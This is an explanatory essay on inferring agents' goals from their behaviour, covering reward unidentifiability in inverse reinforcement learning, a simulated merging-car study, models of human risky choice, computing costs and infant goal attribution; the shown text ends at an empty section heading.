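Inverse planning can't separate these two goals. From every cell, the best plan for one is also the best plan for the other, so the planner gives each step the same probability under both. An observer who starts out thinking the goals equally likely will still think so, however many walks they watch.

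Then builders knock down the wall next to cell 1 and add cells 0, −1 and −2 beyond it.

| Where the agent is | If it wants cell 1 | If it wants to be far from cell 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Cells 2 to 5 | Goes left | Goes left |
| Cell 1, before the extension | Stays | Stays |
| Cell 1, after the extension | Stays | Goes left |
| Cells 0 and −1 | Goes right | Goes left |

One walk in the longer corridor would show which goal the agent has, but an observer who wants to predict that first walk has to choose between the goals beforehand.

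### Why many rewards fit one policy

A reward function that gives every outcome the same score fits any behaviour, because it makes all policies equally good. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) mentions the all-zero reward as an example. Observers can exclude this case by assuming the agent is noisily rational, since such an agent would choose at random if it had nothing to gain.

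*Potential shaping* is harder to exclude. In 1999 Ng, Harada and Russell proved that an agent's best policies stay the same if its reward R changes to

R′ = R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Here s is the situation before an action and s′ is the situation after it. The discount factor γ scales down a reward for each step the agent waits. Φ can be any function that assigns a number to each situation. The agent gains γΦ(s′) when it enters a situation and loses Φ(s′) when it leaves. The loss comes one step later, so discounting scales it to γΦ(s′), which cancels the gain.

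Suppose the agent in the corridor earns 10 points on reaching cell 1, where the walk ends, and γ is 0.9. At the start, the direct walk from cell 3 is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 points. Let Φ be 5 for cell 2 and 0 for the other cells. Stepping into cell 2 then earns 4.5 points, and stepping from there into cell 1 earns 10 − 5 = 5, so the walk is still worth 4.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 9 points. If the agent wanders to cell 4 and back first, the walk is worth 7.29 points under either reward. The second reward makes the agent look as if it enjoys cell 2, but nothing it does could confirm or refute that. In the 5 by 5 room, the observer can freely choose 25 values of Φ, one for each cell.

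*Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) gives the general reason why behaviour doesn't fully reveal goals. Choices depend only on the differences between the long-run values of the available actions, so raising all of those values equally doesn't change what an agent chooses. For example, a free dessert with every main course wouldn't affect which one a diner orders.

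### Rewards that agree only until the surroundings change

Potential shaping alone does not harm prediction, because the original and shaped rewards lead to the same best policies in any environment, as long as γ stays the same. The corridor shows a more serious ambiguity, which depends on the environment's *dynamics*, the rule for what each action leads to. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) analyses it in detail. If an action can have several results, changing the reward for each result does not affect the agent's behaviour, provided the average reward stays the same. The reward for a result that never happens can take any value. Before the extension, the agent could not move from cell 1 to cell 0, so its behaviour gave no information about the reward for that move.

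Skalse and Abate illustrate the first case with a slippery grid. An agent that tries to go right slides straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, with equal probability. The other directions work the same way. One reward function gives 3 points for moving straight right and nothing for the diagonals. Another takes away 3 points for moving straight right but gives 3 for either diagonal to the right. Under both, moves to the left have the opposite scores, and moves straight up or down score nothing. Trying to go right then earns 1 point on average under either reward, and the two produce identical behaviour. If the floor stops being slippery, an agent with the first reward will go right and one with the second will go left.

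Skalse and Abate prove that if an environment's dynamics change in even one situation, the reward functions that fit the old behaviour include some that disagree with each other as much as possible in the new environment. They measure disagreement on a scale from 0, for reward functions that rank all policies in the same order, to 1, for the greatest possible disagreement.

This is a worst-case result. It allows for agents that care whether they slid diagonally, and few real agents do. An observer who could safely ignore such strange rewards might predict much better, but would need a reason other than the agent's behaviour to ignore them.

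### Wanting something else and planning badly

So far we have assumed that the observer knows how the agent plans. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop this assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They represent a person as a reward function R and a planner p, which turns the reward into a policy and includes all the person's biases. Even an observer who knows the whole policy has to work out both R and p from it.

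Behaviour alone doesn't rule out any reward, because for every reward there is some planner that turns it into the observed policy. Four explanations of the walk to cell 1 are:

| What the agent wants | How it plans |
|---|---|
| To be in cell 1 | It picks the best plan |
| To avoid cell 1 | It picks the worst plan |
| Nothing | It follows a fixed list of moves |
| To make the moves on that list | It takes whichever move scores highest at once |

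Preferring the simplest explanation can't even show whether the agent likes cell 1 or hates it. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. Running the planner on the reward gives the policy, so no explanation can be much simpler than the policy itself. The last two explanations in the table consist of the policy and a few extra lines of code, so they are among the simplest possible. The second explanation is about as simple as the first, because it only reverses the reward and the planner.

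The argument depends on a reasonable choice of programming language. Someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation has the shortest program, but they would have to decide beforehand which explanation is sensible.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without proving it, that explanations people find reasonable are more complex than the list-following ones. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various products. A full account of those people's wants and biases would have to specify how strong this effect was for each product, and why it was stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree, within and between cultures, about what counts as rational.

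These ambiguities matter less for predicting an agent than for helping it. An agent that wants to avoid cell 1 and always picks the worst plan will act exactly like one that wants cell 1 and plans well, in every environment, because the two reversals cancel. An observer who mistakes the second agent for the first will still predict its moves perfectly, but will harm it by carrying it to cell 5. The list-following explanations are worse for prediction, because a list of moves for the old corridor doesn't specify what the agent will do in a longer one.

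Armstrong and Mindermann note that watching the agent in more environments doesn't necessarily resolve this kind of ambiguity. Yet people often agree about what someone wants and when they have made a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions, beyond a preference for simplicity, about what others are likely to want and what roughly rational behaviour looks like. For example, when someone loses at chess, we assume that they wanted to win and played badly, not that they were trying to lose and succeeded.

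### Slightly wrong assumptions about planning

An observer who makes such assumptions may get them slightly wrong. Skalse and Abate studied the effects of these errors in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), and concluded in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) that even very mild ones can make the inferred reward very wrong.

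Some errors in the observer's assumptions about the agent are harmless. An observer who correctly assumes noisy rationality but has the wrong value for β, the noise setting, will infer a reward that has the wrong scale but still ranks all policies correctly. An observer who only needs to know the agent's best policy can be wrong about much more, as long as the agent tries every action sometimes and chooses the best ones most often.

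Errors about the discount factor are more dangerous. Suppose someone can borrow £90 now and repay £100 in a year, and their discount factor γ for one year is 0.89. They value the repayment at £89, so the loan is worth taking. An observer who assumes that γ is 0.91 values the repayment at £91, and so has to conclude that the person who takes the loan gets some other benefit from borrowing, worth at least £1. If the loan were a thousand times larger, this imaginary benefit would have to be worth at least £1,000. Skalse and Abate prove that no error in γ or in the dynamics, however small, is safe in every case. With either kind of error, they can't guarantee that the inferred reward will be within 0.5 of the true one on their scale, a distance at which two rewards are almost unrelated.

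Most methods assume that each extra step of delay reduces a reward's value by the same proportion. People probably violate this assumption, since behavioural research suggests that they discount rewards more steeply over short delays than long ones.

A small error about an agent's policy can also reverse the inferred preference. An agent that goes left 50.1 per cent of the time seems to prefer left, and one that goes left 49.9 per cent of the time seems to prefer right. But in the same surroundings, this error makes predictions of the agent's behaviour only very slightly less accurate.

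The theorems cover every possible reward and describe what can go wrong rather than what usually does. Skalse and Abate also cite a 2021 experimental study by Chan and colleagues, which confirmed that wrong models of human behaviour can cause large errors in the inferred reward. The study also found that these errors shrank as the models improved.

### Does a predictor need the true goal?

Someone who only wants to predict an agent could reply that any reward that fits its behaviour will do. Dennett's view supports this. He judges accounts of what someone believes and wants by how well they predict, and he accepts that two different accounts can fit equally well, with no further fact to decide between them. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) makes the similar point that many attributions might give identical predictions in every situation we care about.

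An agent's behaviour reveals enough about its goals to predict what it will do, as long as its environment stays the same. Skalse and Abate prove that if an agent is noisily rational in the way the observer assumes, any reward that fits its policy exactly ranks all policies in that environment the same way the true reward does. The observer can learn from the agent's mistakes how much worse the other actions are. If the agent never makes mistakes, the observer learns only which actions are best, which is still enough for prediction.

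Any reward that fits an agent's behaviour is good enough for prediction while the surroundings stay the same, but an observer with plenty of data could then also predict the agent by copying its policy. Inferring the goal was supposed to help most when the surroundings change, and in that case rewards that fit the same behaviour can give different predictions. "Wants cell 1" and "wants to be far from cell 5" both predict the agent's behaviour in the old corridor, but only one predicts it correctly in the new one. The argument that goals carry over better than policies therefore needs a way to choose among the rewards that fit the observed behaviour.

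### Narrowing the choice

Watching an agent in different environments can help an observer infer its reward, because each environment rules out some of the rewards that fit the others. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proves that some ambiguity remains even after unlimited feedback in a single environment. However, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a 2022 proof that, if the environments' dynamics differ enough, a reward can carry over to a new environment without being fully identified.

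Observing an agent in as few as two environments can be enough to recover its goals. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) studied how to choose those environments. Their method first uses one or more expert demonstrations from every available environment to estimate the reward roughly. It then repeatedly selects the environment where another demonstration should most reduce the remaining uncertainty, and collects one there. In their experiments, this approach needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than other methods to learn a reward that transferred equally well to new environments.

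These results are consistent with Skalse and Abate's theorem because Villin and colleagues use several environments and assume that the reward depends only on the situation and the action, not on where the action leads. They also assume that the observer knows which features of a situation might matter to the agent and how noisy its choices are. If the assumed noise level is wrong, their guarantees still hold, but with an added error proportional to how far the agent falls short of the assumed behaviour. For environments outside the available set, some error may remain however many demonstrations the observer collects.

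The method suits a laboratory where researchers can easily change the weight or friction of the objects a robot handles, but someone watching a stranger in the street has to wait for the surroundings to change by themselves.

Observers can also ask questions, such as which of two routes is better. Larian and colleagues compared demonstrations with this and other kinds of feedback. Demonstrations narrowed the possible rewards most when the observer could make only five requests. With unlimited requests, comparisons narrowed them most, because they can cover routes that a sensible agent would never take. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) also proposes collecting behaviour on tasks where the reward is already known and learning from it how behaviour relates to rewards.

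Otherwise the observer has to rely on assumptions about what agents tend to want. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) considers two: that the reward is zero almost everywhere, or that it has a simple mathematical structure. In the corridor, an observer who makes the first assumption will favour "wants cell 1", which needs a reward in only one cell, over a score that rises with every step away from cell 5. If the agent is really avoiding the machine in cell 5, that observer will be confidently wrong about the extension.

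Such assumptions work better for familiar kinds of agent. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* notes that we can usually guess that an animal is feeding, fleeing, fighting or mating. We are often unsure about both the goals and the beliefs of a language model, so its behaviour fits many more explanations.

### Policies have the same gap

Predicting actions directly doesn't avoid this problem. An observer who has seen the agent only in the old corridor has no record of what it does in cell 1 when there is no wall. The scripts "go left until you meet a wall" and "go left until you reach cell 1" both fit every walk so far but give different predictions for the next one. A neural network's prediction for the new corridor depends on which situations the network treats as similar. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that the reward is also unidentifiable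 for situations the agent never meets.

Even knowing an agent's goal may not be enough to predict what it will do. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives the example of a medical AI that always chooses the treatment it expects to work best. The AI has learned exactly how well two treatments work in ordinary patients. It must then choose treatments for patients who also take a second drug, which holds their blood pressure at a healthy level. The table shows two models of the disease that the AI might have learned, with success rates calculated from the paper's equations.

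| Patients | Model | Treatment A works | Treatment B works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary patients | Either | 40% | 60% |
| Patients on the second drug | First | 20% | 80% |
| Patients on the second drug | Second | 80% | 40% |

Both models fit everything the observer has seen, including how often each treatment worked at each level of blood pressure. Under the first model the AI will keep choosing B, and under the second it will switch to A. The observer knows what the AI wants and that it chooses well, but not what it believes about the causes of the disease.

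Bellot and colleagues derive a test for whether past behaviour rules out at least one decision in the new setting. In this example, past behaviour rules out neither decision. Watching the AI in several environments can narrow the possibilities, as it does for rewards. But if the AI knows only that something has changed, not how, an observer can't rule out any decision from its past behaviour.

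## What each kind of prediction costs in data and computing time

Watching an agent in more environments narrows down what it might want, but observers rarely have long to watch and may have even less time to compute. A driver, for example, has to predict what another car will do before it does it. Few studies have compared how much data and computing time goal-based and action-level prediction need on the same task. Swamy, Schulz and colleagues did so with a simulated robot car in *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI* (human–robot interaction), published in 2019.

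### Merging in front of another driver

The robot car is in the middle lane of a three-lane road. Two trucks ahead block the middle and right lanes, so it has to move left. A car with a simulated human driver is behind it, in the middle or left lane. The robot can let this car pass before changing lanes, or pull in front and rely on the driver to make room. Pulling in front earns more reward because the robot loses less time, but a robot that doesn't predict that the driver will react will rate it as a bad choice.

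The simulated driver plans five steps ahead and weighs five goals: keeping away from the robot car, keeping to the middle of a lane, staying on the road, moving forward, and avoiding sharp steering or acceleration. Swamy and colleagues compared three ways the robot could learn to deal with this driver.

One learner had no model of the driver at all. It improved the robot's own policy by trial and error. An action-level learner trained a neural network to predict the driver's next moves from both cars' recent movements and the robot's plan. A goal-based learner assumed that the driver was maximising

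θ₁φ₁ + θ₂φ₂ + θ₃φ₃ + θ₄φ₄ + θ₅φ₅,

where each φ scores a plan on one of the five considerations and each θ is the weight the driver gives it. This learner estimated the weights by inverse reinforcement learning. It then predicted the driver's moves by working out the best plan for someone with those weights.

The action-level and goal-based learners used their predictions in the same way. The robot looked for the plan u that maximised

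R(u, h(u)),

where h(u) is the driver's predicted response to the plan and R is the robot's total reward over the next few steps. Only h differed between the two. This makes the study a fairly direct test of whether inferring goals helps, although Swamy and colleagues scored the learners by the robot's reward, not by the accuracy of the predictions.

In the first experiment, the goal-based learner's assumptions were exactly right. It was given the five considerations and the driver's planning method, and had to learn only how much weight the driver gave each consideration. Its assumption that the driver could read the robot's plan was true of the simulated driver but wouldn't be true of a real one. Both learners started with recordings of the driver alone on the road.

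| Learner | Further data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-based | Recordings of the driver near a car moving at constant speed | Pulled in front from the start, and improved with data |
| Action-level | The same kind of recordings | Did not improve |
| Action-level | The robot's own attempts at the task | Did not improve |
| Action-level | Its own attempts, plus examples of the best possible driving | Caught up after about ten times as much data |
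| No model of the driver | The robot's own attempts | Used several orders of magnitude more data and never caught up |

The goal-based learner did well before it had any data on how the driver reacted to anything. Its formula included the driver's desire to avoid collisions, so it predicted that the driver would slow down if the robot pulled in front. The network made similar predictions about a driver alone on the road. But its data had no examples of a driver reacting to another car, so its predictions barely changed with the robot's plan, and the robot decided to wait.

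Letting the robot gather its own data didn't help, because a robot that always waits never collects data on what happens when it pulls in front. The network improved only when Swamy and colleagues added examples from a robot that could already predict how the driver would respond. They admit that this is a kind of cheating, but suggest that recordings of people driving among other people might sometimes serve the same purpose. They write in the main text that the network matched the goal-based learner, but they note in a caption that on average its robot still let the other car pass first.

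The tenfold difference therefore applies only when the network has the right kind of data. With the other two kinds, no amount that Swamy and colleagues tried was enough. The goal-based learner was also somewhat lucky, because it would have failed in the same way if its early data had led it to give collisions no weight and the later recordings hadn't shown the driver reacting.

The poor result of the learner with no model is harder to interpret. Unlike the others, it had no information about how the cars would respond to steering and acceleration, and it couldn't plan ahead while driving. Swamy and colleagues also chose a widely used algorithm rather than one that uses limited data efficiently.

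### Drivers who break the assumptions

Real drivers won't match anyone's assumptions exactly, so Swamy and colleagues changed the simulated driver in eight ways without updating the goal-based learner's formula to match. One driver had blind spots, one looked only a single step ahead, and one swerved as soon as the robot angled slightly towards its lane. Others had different preferences, such as not wanting a car in their blind spot. A panicking driver stopped whenever another car came within two car lengths behind it. An aggressive driver tried to get in front of the robot instead of keeping away from it.

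The goal-based learner did better at first across these tests. With enough data, including specially chosen data, the action-level learner matched it in most of them but didn't do better.

The goal-based learner wrongly predicted that the aggressive driver would slow down a lot. The robot's planner looked only a few steps ahead, and over that distance it wasn't worth pulling in front of someone who wouldn't give way. The wrong prediction made pulling in front seem worthwhile, and over the whole drive it did earn more reward. The error compensated for the planner's short horizon, so the higher reward doesn't show that a wrong theory of the driver predicts better than a network. The action-level learner's predictions improved with more data, but the robot's reward did not.

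In another task, wrong predictions could just as easily make short-sighted planning worse. Swamy and colleagues expect that an action-level model will generally do better than a goal-based one if it has enough suitable data.

The choice of task also favoured the goal-based learner. In an earlier version of the study, the robot came up behind another car and had to get it to move aside. Most wrong predictions still had the driver moving out of the way, so they led to the right plan. Swamy and colleagues then designed the merging task so that predicting the robot's influence on the driver would matter. Many everyday predictions may be more like the earlier task, where a better model of the driver helps very little.

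Swamy and colleagues also took learners trained on the original driver and tested them on the changed drivers without further training. The goal-based learner generally did better. The drivers who looked only one step ahead, those with weaker control of the car and those who panicked all drove more slowly, so they were easier to pull in front of. The goal-based robot kept pulling in front and sometimes earned more than it had with the original driver. The network's training data included no such slow driving, and it predicted these drivers badly. Both learners did well with the drivers who swerved early or protected their blind spots, because these drivers behaved much like the original.

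These results fit the argument that goals carry over to new circumstances better than action records do. But a robot that always pulled in front, without predicting anything, would also have done well with slower drivers. The network also had far less data than today's forecasting systems. Trained on about 100,000 real driving scenes, Waymo's MotionLM predicted individual road users about as well as systems that predict destinations first. A goal-based model's advantage is probably greatest when data are scarce.

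### How much data is a theory worth?

Swamy and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches, relying mainly on assumptions about the driver at first and then on a flexible model as data accumulate. Psychologists and computer scientists have tested a similar idea with real people choosing between gambles. For example, most people would rather get nothing than take an equal chance of winning or losing $100, even though both options are worth the same on average.

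These studies show how much less data an observer needs when it starts with assumptions about how people decide, as an inverse planner does. They don't compare inferring goals with predicting actions, because every model in them can assume that people want money.

The most successful theory in these studies is BEAST ("Best Estimate and Sampling Tools"). It assumes that people estimate each gamble's average payoff and also imagine a few possible results, with several biases. For instance, they may expect the worst or treat all outcomes as equally likely.

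*Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, 2019) describes a competition to predict people's choices in 60 new problems after training on 210 others. Of the 20 entries, only one used no psychological theory, and it came 16th. The winning entry fed BEAST's predictions, along with measures based on BEAST's assumptions, into a machine-learning algorithm. An entry based on BEAST without machine learning came second, and its predictions were not significantly worse than the winner's.

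The organisers also converted each entry's error into a number of people. An observer would have to see about 24 people face a problem before their average choice predicted the next person's choice better than the winning entry did. For the entry without theory, 15 people would be enough.

Bourgin, Peterson and colleagues (2019), in *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions*, tested how the value of a theory changes with the amount of data. They trained a neural network to reproduce BEAST's predictions of choices in about 100,000 invented problems. They then trained this network further on real people's choices and compared it with a network that had started from random settings. The real data covered 13,006 problems, a fifth of which they kept for testing. The table shows their results, converted into typical errors in predicting the share of people who chose each gamble.

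| Real data used for training | Network that started from BEAST | Network that started at random |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (about 100 problems) | 12.6 points | 19.7 points |
| 100% (about 10,400 problems) | 9.72 points | 9.73 points |

Starting from BEAST reduced the typical error by more than a third with 100 problems, but made almost no difference with 10,400. Most of the advantage had already gone with a quarter of the data, when the gap between the two networks' squared errors was only about 4 per cent of what it had been with 1 per cent. Starting from BEAST still saved computing time, because that network needed fewer passes through the data.

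With enough data, a strict theory can make predictions worse. In *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021) trained a series of networks, each with fewer built-in assumptions than the last, on most of a set of nearly 10,000 problems in which people chose between two gambles. One of the strictest networks could learn only how much people value different amounts of money, while the freest could learn any relation between the gambles and people's choices.

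Theories designed by people tended to predict better than the networks when the networks had only as much data as earlier experiments had provided. With the full dataset, the least constrained network did better, correctly predicting which gamble most people would choose in 84.8 per cent of problems, compared with 81.4 per cent for the strict network. Peterson and colleagues also built a compromise model that could switch between two ways of valuing money and two ways of weighing probabilities, depending on the gambles. It kept the familiar parts of the older theories but did not assume that people use the same ones for every problem. It scored 84.2 per cent and needed less data than the least constrained network.

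### When more data isn't enough

A large dataset may not represent the people an observer wants to predict. In *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making*, Thomas, Straub and colleagues (2024) took networks trained on Bourgin and colleagues' large collection of choices made online and tested them on choices made in a laboratory. One network had a typical error of about 11 points on new problems from the online collection but 14 on those from the laboratory. BEAST's error on the same laboratory problems was about 10 points, though its settings had been fitted to other choices from that laboratory study.

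In the largest available dataset, which was collected online, participants' choices were closer to 50:50 than in the laboratory data, even when one gamble was clearly better. Thomas and colleagues suspected that more of the online choices were guesses or slips. They took a network trained on the laboratory data and added the assumptions that some people guess and the rest choose somewhat erratically. This explained more than half of the difference between the datasets, which could not have been learned from the online dataset's size alone.

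Theory may also remain useful when data are plentiful. In *Predicting human decisions with behavioural theories and machine learning*, Plonsky, Apel and colleagues (2025) report that their model combining BEAST with machine learning predicted choices in two large datasets more accurately than neural networks trained on extensive data. It also predicted choices well in new experimental settings. Bourgin and colleagues used BEAST only as a starting point for training, so further training can gradually erase its influence. The combined model keeps BEAST's predictions among its inputs, which may be why it still benefits from them.

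The theory has to be good, though. In one set of problems from the 2018 competition, BEAST's predictions were as accurate as predictions based on the choices of about 15 people. The equivalent number was about 7 for prospect theory, the best-known psychological account of risky choice, and less than one for a simple rule called the priority heuristic. Erev, Tarabeih and Barkan (2026), in *On the Cost of Conforming to Reviewers’ Expectations*, report that entries built on prospect theory also did badly in a 2015 competition, where all the leading models used BEAST's assumptions. Erev helped to develop BEAST and organise both competitions, but any team could enter any model, and the organisers scored the entries on choices the teams hadn't seen.

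A good theory can also be hard to apply. BEAST needs numerical payoffs and probabilities, which people often don't have when they choose. *Predicting Human Choice Between Textually Described Lotteries* (2025) used gambles described only in words, such as one that is consistent but never pays an unusually large amount. Language models trained on people's choices predicted better than models that included BEAST. Like Centaur, though, these language models had already learned from large amounts of text.

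### One planning problem for every goal

A goal-based observer who saves data may have to spend more computing time. An inverse planner works out what the agent would do under each goal on its list, so the time it needs is roughly

number of goals × time to solve one planning problem.

In the 5 by 5 room, both methods need little computation. A simple planner can go through all 25 cells, check where each of the four moves leads, and update each cell's estimated distance to the destination. Each pass takes 100 checks, and eight passes are enough to find the distance from every cell. Doing this for 25 possible destinations takes at most 20,000 checks, which a computer can do almost instantly. The neural network in Swamy and colleagues' study needs about 33,000 multiplications between its three main layers to make one prediction, so neither method is usefully faster in a room this small.

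The number of possible goals and the number of situations can both grow very quickly. If the agent may want to visit any combination of the 25 cells, there are 2²⁵ possible goals, or about 34 million. If the room also has ten doors that may each be open or shut, there are 25 × 2¹⁰ = 25,600 situations instead of 25, so each round of checks takes about a thousand times as long. The network's running time doesn't depend on how many goals the agent could have. Predicting well in such a room may require a larger network and much more data, but most of that extra work comes before the network has to make a prediction.

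Blokpoel, van Rooij and colleagues proved that inferring goals by Bayesian inverse planning is NP-hard in general, so probably no efficient method works in every case. They argue that people can still infer goals quickly because everyday situations are restricted in ways that make the problem easier.

Three restrictions could help keep the computation for the room manageable. The observer could consider only a short list of goals, leave out details that don't affect the agent's route (such as doors it will never reach), or assume that the agent plans only a few steps ahead. With four possible moves at each step, there are 4³ = 64 ways to take three steps but 4⁸ = 65,536 ways to take eight.

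Each restriction is also an assumption about the agent that may be wrong. The patrolling agent, for example, matched no goal on a list of destinations. Someone who assumes that an agent looks only three steps ahead will misread one that makes a detour now to save time later.

The observer can also save time by storing plans. As long as the room stays the same, it can solve each planning problem once and then look up the probability of each new action under each goal. It has to plan again when the room changes, such as when someone moves a bookcase, which is also when inferring goals is most useful.

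Inverse reinforcement learning usually takes more computing than choosing from a list, because the observer has to plan again each time they adjust the weights. Using the learned reward can also take a lot of computing. In the merging task, the robot had to consider many plans of its own and work out the driver's best response to each, while the action-level learner could get each response from a single run of its network.

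Some action-level models take a lot of computation to run. Centaur has about 70 billion parameters, so it needs roughly that many multiplications for every word or part of a word it processes. An inverse planner in a small maze is far faster. ROTE takes a while to write its programs, but it can then make long forecasts quickly.

### "I think that you think"

Planning gets harder when the other agent is also trying to predict the observer. To predict which way an oncoming pedestrian will step, a woman may have to consider which way he thinks she will step, which depends on which way he thinks she expects him to step, and so on without end.

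*Game Theory of Mind* (Yoshida, Dolan and Friston, 2008) limits the depth of this regress. Its example is a stag hunt, a game in which each of two hunters can catch a rabbit alone but needs the other's help to catch a stag, which is worth more. Each hunter moves along a line of 16 positions, with the rabbit at position 4 and the stag at position 12.

A first-order hunter ignores the other hunter's goals. A hunter of any higher order assumes that the other is one order below it, as in the level-k theories of economic games. The observer works out the first-order plans, then the best reply to them, then the best reply to that. Each extra order adds another round of planning, up to a limit the observer chooses.

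An agent's order, or how deeply it reasons, makes a large difference to its behaviour. In Yoshida and colleagues' simulations, pairs of low-order hunters went after the rabbit, while pairs of high-order hunters cooperated to catch the stag. An observer who knows what the hunters want but not their order could therefore predict the wrong animal.

The observer can infer the order with Bayes' rule, just as an inverse planner infers a goal. In simulated games where the observer already knew the payoffs, the correct order became clear after about 60 moves, which is a lot of data to collect about one opponent.

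Even with limited depth, each plan has to cover all 16 × 16 = 256 combinations of the two hunters' positions, and each further agent would multiply that number by 16.

*A Computable Game-Theoretic Framework for Multi-Agent Theory of Mind* offers a way to estimate depth as a game goes on. It uses levels that start at 0 for agents who act at random or follow a simple rule. The probability that an agent reasons at level k is

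e^(−λ) λᵏ / k!,

where λ is the average level. If λ is 1.5, about 81 per cent of agents are at levels 0 to 2, and fewer than 2 per cent are above level 4. Very deep reasoners are so rare under this assumption that an observer loses little by ignoring them.

After each round, the observer updates the estimate of λ. They start with two numbers, a and b, whose ratio a/b is their first guess. After m rounds, the new estimate is

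(a + sum of the levels observed) / (b + m).

Suppose a is 3 and b is 2, so the first guess is 1.5. If the opponent then plays at levels 1, 1 and 2, the estimate becomes (3 + 4) / (2 + 3) = 1.4. The update takes almost no computing, but the observer has to work out which level each move came from.

The computing time needed for planning depends on what agents assume about each other. If each agent assumes that everyone else reasons exactly one level below it, an observer who reasons up to level K must solve about K planning problems at the start and can then reuse the answers. If agents instead allow for a mixture of lower levels, their best plans change whenever the estimated mixture changes, so the observer must solve about K problems at every update. With K = 3 and an update after each of 100 rounds, the observer must solve about 300 planning problems instead of 3.

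An exact solution for the mixture may not be computable, because the agent has to plan while unsure which kind of opponent it faces. The framework avoids this by finding the value of each action against each level and averaging those values according to the levels' probabilities. A known weakness of this shortcut is that it treats the uncertainty as if it would disappear after the next move, so it assigns no value to making a move just to find out what kind of opponent the agent faces. The paper presents no experiments, so it doesn't show how much accuracy the shortcut loses.

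A low limit on reasoning depth may be enough for predicting people. Zhu and colleagues scored their models of two-player games on a scale where random guessing gets 0 and their neural network gets 100. A model in which everybody reasons one step ahead, dislikes risk and makes some errors scored 82. One that fixed the depth at two steps but let the amount of error vary between games scored 96. Letting the depth vary as well raised the score only to 97. But the players had no chance to learn from their results, so the same limit might be too low for experienced players in a longer game.

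### The costs side by side

The table gives the data and computing time each method typically needs when its assumptions are roughly right. "Training" means work the observer can do before meeting the particular agent or situation.

| Approach | Data | Training | Each prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | Many recorded actions, including situations like those to come | Long for a large network | One run of the network per step |
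| Inverse planning | A few of the agent's actions, plus a map and a list of goals | Little or none | One planning problem per goal, or a look-up if nothing has changed |
| Inverse reinforcement learning | Few demonstrations if the observer knows what might matter to the agent | Repeated planning while adjusting the reward | One planning problem |
| Latent strategy | Many encounters with the same or similar agents | Long, usually with practice in the task | One run of the network |
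| Scripts written by a language model | A short record of the agent's actions | None beyond training the language model | Slow at first, then very fast |
| Nested reasoning to level K | Enough moves to estimate the other agent's depth, plus the payoffs | About K planning problems, if each agent assumes the others are one level below | A look-up, or about K planning problems if beliefs about the mixture of levels have changed |

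## Which kind of prediction people use

People predict one another all day, usually from little data and with no time for long calculations, so their methods might show which kinds of prediction are practical. Baker's maze experiments suggest that adults reason somewhat like inverse planners, and Jara-Ettinger and Dunham argue that people also rely on roles. Experiments on infants, imitation, habits and games suggest that people use several levels of prediction and move between them. But few of these experiments check whether people's predictions are right, so they are better evidence of which methods people use than of which work best.

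### A reaching hand and a jumping ball

In 1998 the psychologist Amanda Woodward showed infants a hand reaching for one of two toys. Researchers have since used her procedure many times, and *Infants' Understanding of Object-Directed Action* describes it step by step. Infants aged six and nine months watched the hand repeatedly grasp the same toy until they began to lose interest. The experimenters then swapped the toys' positions, and the hand either followed its old path to the other toy or took a new path to the original one. Infants tend to look longer at things that surprise them, and these infants looked longer when the hand grasped the other toy.

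An observer who had learned only the hand's movements should have found the new path more surprising. The infants seemed to care more about which toy the hand was reaching for.

Gergely, Nadasdy and colleagues (1995), in *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age*, borrowed Dennett's term and argued that infants who attribute a goal to an agent should be able to predict what it will do in a new situation. They showed 12-month-olds a ball jumping over a barrier to reach its goal, then removed the barrier. Infants looked longer when the ball kept jumping than when it went straight to the goal, even though the jump was familiar and the straight path was new. Infants who had earlier seen the ball jump with no barrier in its way showed no such difference.

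Wagner's *12 month old infants represent probable endings of motion events* describes the theory that Gergely and Csibra built on these results. According to the theory, infants represent a goal, an action and the constraints of the surroundings, and expect the agent to reach the goal with the least effort. An inverse planner makes nearly the same assumption.

Efficient movement may also help infants identify a goal in the first place. In *Nine-months-old infants do not need to know what the agent prefers*, one group of infants saw an agent go around a wall to reach the only object present. Another group saw the agent take the same path with no wall there. The experimenters then added a second object and expected only the first group to be surprised if the agent went to it, because only that group had seen an efficient route. A later review of infant studies cites the experiment as evidence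 that infants see an efficient detour as directed at a goal.

Infants treat climbing a hill or reaching over a barrier as directed at a goal months or years before they can do these things themselves. *Infants rationally infer the goals of other people's reaches* (Woo, 2023) cites many experiments with such findings as evidence against the theory that infants understand other people's goals by performing the same actions themselves.

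Infants could pass all these tests without a full theory of mind. In *Teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations*, Csibra and Gergely (1998) suggest that infants consider only the real obstacles and the outcome, without attributing beliefs or desires to anyone, an approach they call the *teleological stance*. The simpler version of Baker and colleagues' food-truck model, in which the student always knows where the trucks are, makes the same simplification. An observer who reasons this way can predict actions from goals, but the predictions will be wrong when the agent is mistaken about its surroundings.

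### Do infants follow the goal or the path?

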